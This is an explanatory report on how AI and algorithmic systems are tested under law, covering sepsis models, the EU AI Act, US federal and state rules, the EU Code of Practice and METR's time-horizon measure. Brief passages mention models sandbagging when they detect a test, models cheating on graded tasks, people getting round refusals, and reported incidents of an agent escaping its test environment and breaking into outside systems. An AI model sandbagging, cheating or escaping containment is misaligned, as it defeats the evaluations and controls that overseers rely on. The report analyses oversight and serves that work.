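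A small hospital would struggle to follow the proposal. One that admits 2,000 patients a year, 2% of whom develop sepsis, would have 40 cases a year. If the model catches 24 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 45% to 74%. If the measured AUC is 0.85, the true value could be from about 0.77 to 0.93, so the hospital could not tell whether its model works as it does at Michigan or at MetroHealth. Estimating sensitivity to within five percentage points would take about 370 cases, or nine years of patients, but Epic replaced the first version of its model after four years.

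The work also takes a lot of staff time. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) spent 115 hours over eight to ten months auditing two models for end-of-life planning at Stanford. At that rate, a hospital would need nearly 600 hours to check ten models once a year, or roughly a third of one analyst's time. Stanford has staff whose job is this kind of work, but a 25-bed rural hospital may have nobody who could extract the scores.

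The effect of treatment on outcomes is a harder problem because it gets worse once the model is in use. The silent run in step 1 gives fairly clean evidence, but every later test uses patients whose care the alerts may have changed. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but couldn't because the hospitals depended on the alerts. A hospital could withhold alerts from a few randomly chosen patients to see what happens without them, though few ethics committees would readily agree to this for a disease that kills so quickly.

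The word "replaced" in Youssef and colleagues' title also seems too strong. A hospital has to decide whether to buy a model before it has any scores of its own, so outside studies are its only evidence at that point. They remain useful afterwards. The small hospital with 40 cases will get a better estimate by starting from the range at the four large systems and letting its own results shift that estimate a little than by using its 40 cases alone.

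Small hospitals could validate the model together, as employers do in the cooperative studies that the hiring Guidelines encourage. Ten of them would have about 400 cases a year in total. But a pooled figure is an average, so it could look acceptable even if the model failed at one hospital. California's statewide study of the Public Safety Assessment similarly provided little information about Sacramento.

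Alternatively, the vendor could do most of the testing work. In 2024 Epic released free software that hospitals can use to test models on their own data. This makes testing much cheaper, and for many hospitals it may be the only realistic way to test at all. They would still have to decide for themselves what counts as sepsis and when it starts. If Michigan Medicine had used Epic's definitions in 2021, its result would probably have been much closer to Epic's.

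## High-risk AI systems: the EU AI Act and US federal agencies

A company that sells a sepsis alert to European hospitals already has to comply with medical device law. From August 2028, it will usually also have to meet the testing rules of the EU's 2024 AI Act. These rules cover two kinds of "high-risk" system. The first is AI inside a product that already needs an outside safety check under other EU law, as many medical devices do. The second is stand-alone AI for a listed use, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or estimating whether someone will reoffend. Makers of general-purpose AI models have separate duties. The US Congress has passed no equivalent law, but the federal government has told its own agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it.

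### What the Act calls testing

The word "validation" is a poor guide to the AI Act, which defines validation data in the machine-learning developers' sense. *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines it as data for evaluating a trained system and "tuning its non-learnable parameters", meaning the settings that a developer chooses by hand. A validation set may be part of the training data.

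The EU AI Act uses "testing" for what other laws call validation. It defines testing data as data used for an "independent evaluation" to confirm the system's expected performance before sale, and performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The duty to test falls on the provider, the company or public body that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. An organisation that only uses the system is a deployer.

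The main testing rule, Article 9 of the EU AI Act, requires the provider to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The provider sets the thresholds, and nobody outside the company has to approve them in advance.

The Act doesn't explain "probabilistic", and the meaning can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a provider sets a threshold that its CV-screening tool may wrongly reject at most 10% of good candidates, and in a test the tool rejects 8 of 100 good candidates. The tool passes if the threshold applies to the measured rate, but fails if the provider has to be 95% sure that the true rate is below 10%, because a tool with a true rate of 13% could plausibly produce the same result.

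*Article 15* of the EU AI Act limits the provider's freedom by requiring an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life. *Recital 74* ties that level to the intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". (Recitals help courts interpret the Act but impose no duties.) An authority could therefore object to a CV screener that performs far worse than its competitors. But if all such tools predict job performance badly, a bad tool can meet the state of the art.

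Article 15 also requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. Buyers can't use these figures to compare products if vendors measure different things. For example, one vendor might report an AUC for job performance and another how often its tool agrees with recruiters. The Commission has to encourage common benchmarks, but the Act doesn't oblige providers to use them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) compares the Act's legal terms with machine-learning research to inform benchmarks and standards.

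The data rules in the European Commission's *Article 10* apply to training, validation and testing data. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. The provider must also set out its assumptions about what the data measure, which comes close to a requirement to address construct validity. A company that trains a tool on recruiters' past choices would have to write down that it treats being chosen as a sign of being suitable. The Act doesn't forbid that assumption, but an inspector could challenge it. Providers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to do so if no other data would work.

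All of this goes into technical documentation, which must include the metrics, the main characteristics of the test data, and dated and signed test reports. The documentation is for the authorities and any outside assessor, while customers get only the instructions for use.

After a system is sold, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The article sets no interval for repeating the original test. A recruitment vendor can't know which recruits did well unless employers tell it. Employers have to follow the vendor's instructions for using and monitoring the tool, but they have no express duty to compare its scores with recruits' performance. If they don't report outcomes, the vendor may have to rely mostly on complaints.

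### A recruitment tool sold in another country

In a hypothetical example, a Dutch company builds a tool that ranks call-centre applicants by their CVs. It trains the tool on applications to Dutch employers, so the tool learns how each type of Dutch school diploma relates to later performance. The company decides in advance that at least 70% of the recruits the tool recommends must earn a satisfactory rating after a year. In the test 76% do, compared with 60% of all recruits, and the company prints the 76% in the tool's instructions. It then sells the tool in Poland, where schools award different diplomas. There, 62% of the recommended recruits earn a satisfactory rating, compared with 60% of all recruits, so the tool is almost useless in Poland even though it passed its test.

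Under Article 10(4), the data must take into account what is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends the system to be used, as far as the intended purpose requires. Under Article 42, a system is presumed to comply with Article 10(4) if the provider has trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting.

The Dutch company gets no such presumption for Poland, but it can still comply by showing in some other way that its data suit Polish applicants. It could, for example, match each Polish diploma to its nearest Dutch equivalent and explain why the match is sound. An authority that found the tool treating every Polish diploma as unknown would have good reason to reject that explanation.

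A company can earn the presumption in Article 42 without showing that its tool works where it will be used. Suppose the company keeps its Dutch training data but tests the finished tool on 1,000 Polish recruits. This external validation is the best evidence on whether the tool works in Poland, but it doesn't earn the presumption, which covers only systems "trained and tested" on such data. If the company adds Polish CVs to both its training and its test data, it can claim the presumption even if the tool does badly on the test. *Recital 122*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition of the Act, confirms that the presumption concerns only the data requirement, so a tool that predicts poorly in Poland could still fail Article 15 on accuracy. Neither article specifies how many Polish CVs would be enough.

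The company could avoid the question by stating that the tool is for Dutch applicants only. A Polish employer that bought it anyway would be going against the instructions. But under the Act, a system's intended purpose also depends on its sales material, so a brochure in Polish would undermine the disclaimer. Changing the tool later for the Polish market would probably count as a "substantial modification", because it would change the purpose the company had assessed the tool for. The company would then have to assess the tool again.

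Under the US hiring Guidelines, an employer that relies on someone else's validation study must show that the study fits its own case. The AI Act instead requires the vendor to show that its data match the market, and the Polish employer can start using the tool without doing any such analysis.

### Who assesses the system

Before sale, the provider has to go through a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who carries it out, and the 2026 amendments changed the rules for products:

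| Kind of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Other stand-alone uses, including hiring, education, credit, policing and courts | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law |

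The middle row covers the European counterparts of most tools that American courts, banks and employers use. Their providers certify themselves, as described in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation, and checks that its development process matches that documentation. This procedure would catch a missing test report but is unlikely to catch a lax threshold, since the people who review the threshold work for the company that chose it.

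According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, and then monitors the quality management system. It can also run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can refuse a certificate if it finds the threshold inappropriate, but it doesn't set the threshold itself.

Letting most providers assess themselves has practical justifications. The EU was late in setting up notified bodies, the outside assessors, for AI, and requiring one to examine every CV screener would have created a long queue. Notified bodies also charge the companies they assess, so they aren't wholly independent. Authorities can demand the documentation later and fine a provider that broke the rules. But for a hiring or credit tool, the first outsider to look at the threshold may be an inspector following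 up a complaint. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment has worked.

Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. FDA's change control plans work in a similar way, except that FDA reviews them beforehand, while the provider of a self-assessed hiring tool under the Act approves its own plan.

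### New dates and late standards

None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. The requirements will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

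Older systems may be exempt for much longer. The requirements apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Under the Omnibus, selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. So if the Dutch company sells its tool to one employer in Amsterdam in November 2027, it could sell the same tool in Warsaw in 2030 without meeting Article 10. If it retrained the tool on Polish CVs, that might count as a significant change and make the full requirements apply. The exemption could therefore give the company a reason not to improve a badly fitting tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

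The delay happened mainly because the harmonised standards were late. The Act uses words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", which the standards are supposed to turn into methods engineers can follow. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing the standards through a joint committee. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), a presentation by the head of one of the committee's working groups, covers the data requirements. VDE, a German engineering association, names EN 18228 as the standard for risk management. In July 2026 the Omnibus still described the standards as delayed.

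The standards could add a good deal of detail to the text on accuracy, data and testing, including how to choose a metric, how large a test sample should be, how to report uncertainty, and how to document where data came from. A company that followed them would also be legally presumed to comply. The standards are much less likely to contain pass marks, because a general standard has to cover exam grading, border control and job screening, and no single accuracy figure would make sense for all three. Even with the standards in place, the Dutch company would probably still choose its own pass mark of 70%.

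New standards will also reduce outside checking of biometric systems. The provider of such a system must go to a notified body until there are standards or Commission specifications to apply, after which a provider that applies them can do its own assessment.

The Commission originally proposed 2027 and 2028 as the latest dates for the rules to start, with an earlier start if standards and guidance were ready. Legislators chose fixed dates to make the timetable predictable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026). Nils Rauer, a lawyer at the firm, welcomed the delay because he thinks the Act can't work effectively without clear standards. He has a point about legal certainty, since a provider working from the text alone can't know whether an authority will accept its threshold. But a company can test its tool on Polish applicants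 without a European standard, and the delay means it won't have to for another 16 months.

The Omnibus also tries to reduce duplication for product makers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission must now request joint standards covering both the AI Act and existing product law. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where product law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's requirements there. If it decided that the clinical evidence rules for medical devices gave equal protection, device makers might not have to follow some of the Act's testing rules.

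### Federal agencies in the United States

The US rules for federal agencies come from a memorandum to agency heads, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration, which, according to the Federation of American Scientists, also required risk assessments and had a process for waivers. The requirement to manage AI risks therefore survived a change of administration, although a later administration could easily withdraw it. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both documents to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

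The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, fraud detection in benefits, federal hiring, and decisions about pretrial release or the risk of reoffending. Under these rules, a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital would probably have to test a sepsis alert before using it, but a private hospital would not.

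Before using such a system, an agency has to test it in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". If the vendor keeps the model secret, the agency can send queries and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The second method is reliable only if the agency keeps the correct answers to itself, because otherwise the vendor would be evaluating its own system.

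The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data quality and effects on civil rights, and includes a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must keep monitoring for worse performance and for changes in the data or the setting.

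The memorandum sets no pass mark, but the impact assessment has to compare the system's benefits with the agency's existing process. In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 benefit claims are fraudulent. Caseworkers investigate 5,000 claims and find 300 of the fraudulent ones, while an AI tool that picks 5,000 claims finds 450. The tool is better, but 91% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Under the memorandum, the official who signs decides whether that is acceptable.

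Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. Neither California's pretrial law nor the First Step Act requires an agency to stop. There are three ways around the requirement:

- An official can decide that a listed use isn't high-impact after all, because the AI's output isn't a principal basis for the decision. Wisconsin's rule that COMPAS may inform a sentence but not determine it suggests how an agency might argue this.
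- A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and length and the agency's chief AI officer approves it. People should be able to opt out where possible.
- The chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer has to renew the waiver every year.

The rules don't apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems. They also create no rights for the public, so if an untested tool wrongly flags a claimant, the claimant can't sue under the memorandum. The agency is supposed to offer a human review or an appeal where appropriate.

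Since the April deadline, agencies have had to publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a listed use isn't high-impact, or state that they have none. They also publish a yearly list of their AI uses, but they don't have to publish test results or impact assessments. So an outsider can learn that an agency waived testing for a fraud detector, but may never find out how often a tested one is wrong. The public knows much more about PATTERN, the federal prison score, because the Justice Department has to publish its reviews.

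## General-purpose AI models: the EU Code of Practice and US state laws

The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many tasks and be built into many products. A federal agency can test a fraud detector on how well it detects fraud, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use to test it against. The laws on the most powerful of these models therefore focus on whether a model could cause a disaster or help someone else cause one.

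A careless test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon tends to produce a low score, which is also the reassuring result. The company running the test therefore has reason to distrust low scores, whereas a hospital testing a sepsis alert has reason to distrust suspiciously high ones.

### Article 55 and the voluntary Code

The strictest EU duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society that is specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55, the European Union's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires the provider to evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The provider must also document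 adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. According to the European Union's *Recital 114*, providers should evaluate a model particularly before first putting it on the market.

Article 55 does not specify a protocol or an acceptance threshold. Until there is a harmonised standard for these models, it allows providers to rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the rules on evaluation. The chapter's chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic risk duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the training threshold within a few years.

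The Code is voluntary, and the Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

The main benefit of signing the Code is that the Commission will concentrate on whether the company is following it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing does not give the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. The Code works much like FDA guidance, in that a company that doesn't sign must show some other adequate means of compliance, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. Such a company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

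The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### What makes an evaluation rigorous

The Code requires signatories to analyse at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. Their model evaluations can include question sets, benchmarks, practical tasks, and "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. Some testing must be open-ended, so testers can find abilities they weren't looking for.

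The evaluations for a full risk assessment must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which the Code divides into three qualities:

| Quality | What it means in the Code | Examples of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The results are as accurate as science allows in the test setting, without flaws of method that could undermine them | Large enough samples; keeping test questions out of the training data; repeated runs under different conditions; reading the model's outputs closely; preventing bias among human graders |
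| External validity | The results are calibrated well enough to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test | Documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how varied it is |
| Reproducibility | Other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | Peer review; replication by an outside party; giving the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the test data, code and methods |

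To illustrate internal validity, suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it can complete at least half of a certain class of hacking tasks. The company tries 40 tasks and the model completes 18, or 45%. This is below the limit, but with so few tasks the true rate could be from about 31% to 60%. If the company used 400 tasks and again measured 45%, the range would be about 40% to just under 50%, and the company could reasonably conclude that the model was below the limit on tasks of this kind. The Code calls for "large enough" samples but gives no number.

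External validity, which is different from external validation, is easier to show under the Code than it sounds. Suppose the company ran its hacking tasks on a simulated network that nobody was defending, and gave the model two hours for each. It could record that real networks have security staff, so the test may overstate the danger, and that a real attacker could let the model run for a week, so the test may understate it. A regulator who read both notes would know that the test was unrealistic, but not by how much, or whether it overstated or understated the danger overall.

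Wisconsin judges are in much the same position when they read the written cautions on a COMPAS score. The Code gives documentation only as an example of what "may" show external validity, so the AI Office could ask for more. But a provider that carefully documented the differences would have a good argument that it had done what the Code suggests.

The Code does not list construct validity separately. A company that tests a model with multiple-choice questions about viruses has to consider whether the answers are evidence of the model's ability to help someone make a virus. It would have to address this under external validity or when justifying its choice of test.

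### Getting the model to do its best

A model's score depends heavily on how testers use it. Suppose the company in the example first gives the model a plain instruction and one attempt at each task, and the model completes 30% of the tasks. If the company then gives the same model programming tools, more computing time and several attempts, the score rises to 55%, which is over the company's limit.

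The Code calls this work "elicitation" and requires at least state-of-the-art techniques. The testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, so if the company is worried about organised criminals, showing that a beginner failed to misuse it isn't enough. The testers must also test the model as it is expected to be used, including with the tools that customers are likely to connect to it. This is the closest the Code comes to intended use, but it goes beyond the company's own plans, because the tests must also reflect known uses of similar models unless the company can rule out those uses for its own model.

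Testers must also reduce the risk that the model deceives them, a problem that makers of credit scores and sepsis alerts don't face. For example, a model might "sandbag", or deliberately do badly because it has detected a test.

The Code requires companies to test their safeguards separately. Suppose a company accepts that its model can carry out serious attacks, but argues that the model is safe to release because it refuses 99% of requests for help with hacking. The company must then test how easily skilled people can get round the refusals, with cleverly worded prompts or by retraining the model. The more the decision to release the model depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company must test that safeguard.

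The people running the tests need technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code suggests a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, a published evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. Testers should get enough computing power and access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example that would suit most risks and methods, not as a minimum, so a company could defend a shorter test, especially one it has run many times before.

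### Thresholds and reports

Each signatory writes its own acceptance criteria. For the four listed risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. In the hacking example, a company that believes the danger starts at 50% of tasks might set its limit at 40%.

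Unlike California's pretrial law, the Code requires action after a bad result. If the risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria, it may not go ahead with the model as it stands. It must add safeguards, restrict the release or withdraw the model, and then assess the risk again.

But nobody outside the company has to approve the tiers, and the AI Office does not authorise models before release the way the FDA authorises devices. It receives a report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it accepts an interim version. The report has to include all the evaluation results that bear on the risks, how the testers got and scored them, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A reader can use the samples to check whether the model really failed a task or the test software crashed.

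Under the Code, a company generally has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if the case for a model's safety has seriously weakened, for example because the model has gained new tools or someone has developed a much better way to test it. By contrast, a bank can keep using a credit score after statisticians invent a better test, as long as the score still passes the old one.

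### Exceptions to the rules

The full standard applies to the evaluations in the main risk assessment, which a company must complete before release. During development, the company can run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, which don't have to meet the rules on rigour. It decides when to run them, for example each time it has used a certain amount of computing power in training. If the results are worrying, it has to look more closely.

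A company must normally have qualified outsiders evaluate the model as well. It can skip this if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed an assessment, or that was on the market before the Code was published. The new model qualifies only if it scores no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would make it riskier. A qualifying model is also exempt from the six-monthly updates.

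This resembles the 510(k) route for medical devices and could allow the same kind of drift. Suppose a model scores 40 on a benchmark of biological knowledge and its successor scores 41, an increase the company disregards as minor. Once the successor has had its own assessment, it can serve as the reference for a third model that scores 42. The risk is smaller than with devices because the company still has to do its own evaluations and report to the AI Office each time. But the company could take ten small steps without an outside evaluator, and a lightweight benchmark may not detect an important change.

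A company can also go without outside evaluators if it looked for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable in a field with few experts, but a company could use it to avoid outside evaluation by offering unattractive terms. The company does have to justify the lack of an evaluator in its report.

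### Too young a science?

AI companies have objected that the science of evaluation is too immature to support legal duties. Researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities, and a method written into law could soon be obsolete. A company might then spend its time satisfying a bad test instead of developing a better one.

The drafters conceded part of this. One of the Code's recitals describes finding the most effective methods as "an evolving challenge", and the Code prescribes no particular test. It also encourages companies to find more efficient methods that give equal or better safety. But the drafters did not accept uncertainty as a reason to wait. Another recital invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and the rules on safety margins apply the same idea by requiring a company to leave more room for error if its tests are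 unreliable. The chairs also asked for regular reviews of the Code, and the Commission has promised one at least every two years.

This is a good answer to the worry about freezing a method in law, but it is less convincing on what "state of the art" means. The Code defines that as going beyond best practice, and best practice as whatever the providers of these models accept as best. If they all test for manipulation badly, a company that tests slightly less badly can claim to be state of the art. Much of internal validity also doesn't depend on new science. Statisticians have long known how to choose a sample size and why nobody should test a model on questions it has already seen.

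### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission can now evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Detailed rules for its evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets it demand access to a model's code and internal parameters, including every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise the company could see the evaluators' questions and train its model to answer them.

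The Commission can appoint independent experts to run these tests. It considers whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous twelve months, which could count against some of the most experienced evaluators.

So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. In an October speech, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

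The first serious dispute concerns harm during testing. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), writes that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

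Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption is also harder to apply if the model was already on sale when the company tested it. This matters for evaluations because the most dangerous tests, in which a company gives a model tools and removes its safeguards, often take place before release.

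The AI Office is also working out who should count as a qualified outside evaluator. In July it proposed scoring evaluators on their expertise and on their independence from the provider's management, money and operations. Experts discussed the proposal at a workshop. The European Commission's report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, presents the proposal as current views that may change. The Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to another workshop in January 2027, on giving evaluators employee-like access to a company over a long period. Topics include when a company may redact or delay what the evaluators publish.

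### California, New York and Illinois

US state laws require companies to describe their tests but set far fewer requirements for how good the tests must be. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it uses the results in deciding whether to release a model, and how it uses outside assessors.

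When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how far outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The law covers risks such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, if they could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

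The California law doesn't define a valid test, require an outside evaluation or provide for an audit. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to giving models a 40-question quiz about viruses and treating any model that gets fewer than half right as safe. If the developer gives the quiz and publishes the result, it has done what the law requires, even if the model could have scored far higher with a search tool. The main legal check on a weak test is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

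New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, and would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amended act is modelled on California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Faster reporting helps the state respond to an accident but doesn't improve testing before release, which a rule on replication would have come closer to doing.

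Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors check. An auditor who checked only whether a developer had followed its own framework would pass the company with the 40-question quiz. The company would fail if the auditor also checked whether the sample was large enough, whether the model had seen the questions in training and whether testers had given it the right tools. The Code already requires signatories to answer those questions for the models they sell in Europe, so most of the large American developers should already have the evidence if an Illinois auditor asks for it.

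## Whether current AI evaluations would meet these requirements

The best-known measure of what AI models can do is the "time horizon" from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Forecasters use it to predict how soon far more capable AI will arrive, and campaigners for slower development also cite it, so it is a good example to check against the laws described so far. No law requires METR to produce it, and METR doesn't offer it as a validation of any product.

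A model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

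### From tasks to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method as it stood before the November update:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark as right or wrong.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours.
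3. Testers connect the model to software that lets it use tools, and adjust that software on a small set of practice tasks.
4. The model tries each of the main tasks six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it got the mark by cheating, and rescore them.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of a task. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

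In symbols, for a task of length t and a chance of success p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

More capable models have a higher α, and β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

A model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.5 would complete 73% of half-hour tasks, 62% of one-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only 18 minutes, which matters more than the two-hour figure to anyone who needs reliable work.

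A model with an even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning the task length at which it has an even chance of success. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

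By 2026 the tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. In March METR (2026) reported in a research note that fixing a curve-fitting mistake had cut its horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

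### One measurement under three standards

Under Regulation B, the time horizon would correspond to a credit score, because people use it to predict performance. Under the device rules, it would be evidence about a product that contains the model, and under the EU's Code of Practice, it would be one of a company's risk tests.

| | Regulation B | Device rules | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
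| Who must validate? | Fails unless users check it on their own work | Does not apply: METR makes no product | Passes: METR could be a company's outside evaluator |
| What is measured? | Passes: it ranks models by ability | Fails: it has no intended use | Passes in part: it covers software skills, but not biology or manipulation |
| On whose data, against what outcome? | Fails: METR's tasks, with no follow-up at work | Fails: tidy tasks, not the product's users and setting | Passes: METR documents how its tasks differ from real work |
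| What result suffices? | Does not apply: the regulation gives no figure | Fails: nobody fixed a pass mark in advance | Does not apply until a company adopts a limit |
| When is it repeated? | Passes: METR tests new models and corrects its methods | Fails: some new versions go untested | Passes in part, for the same reason |

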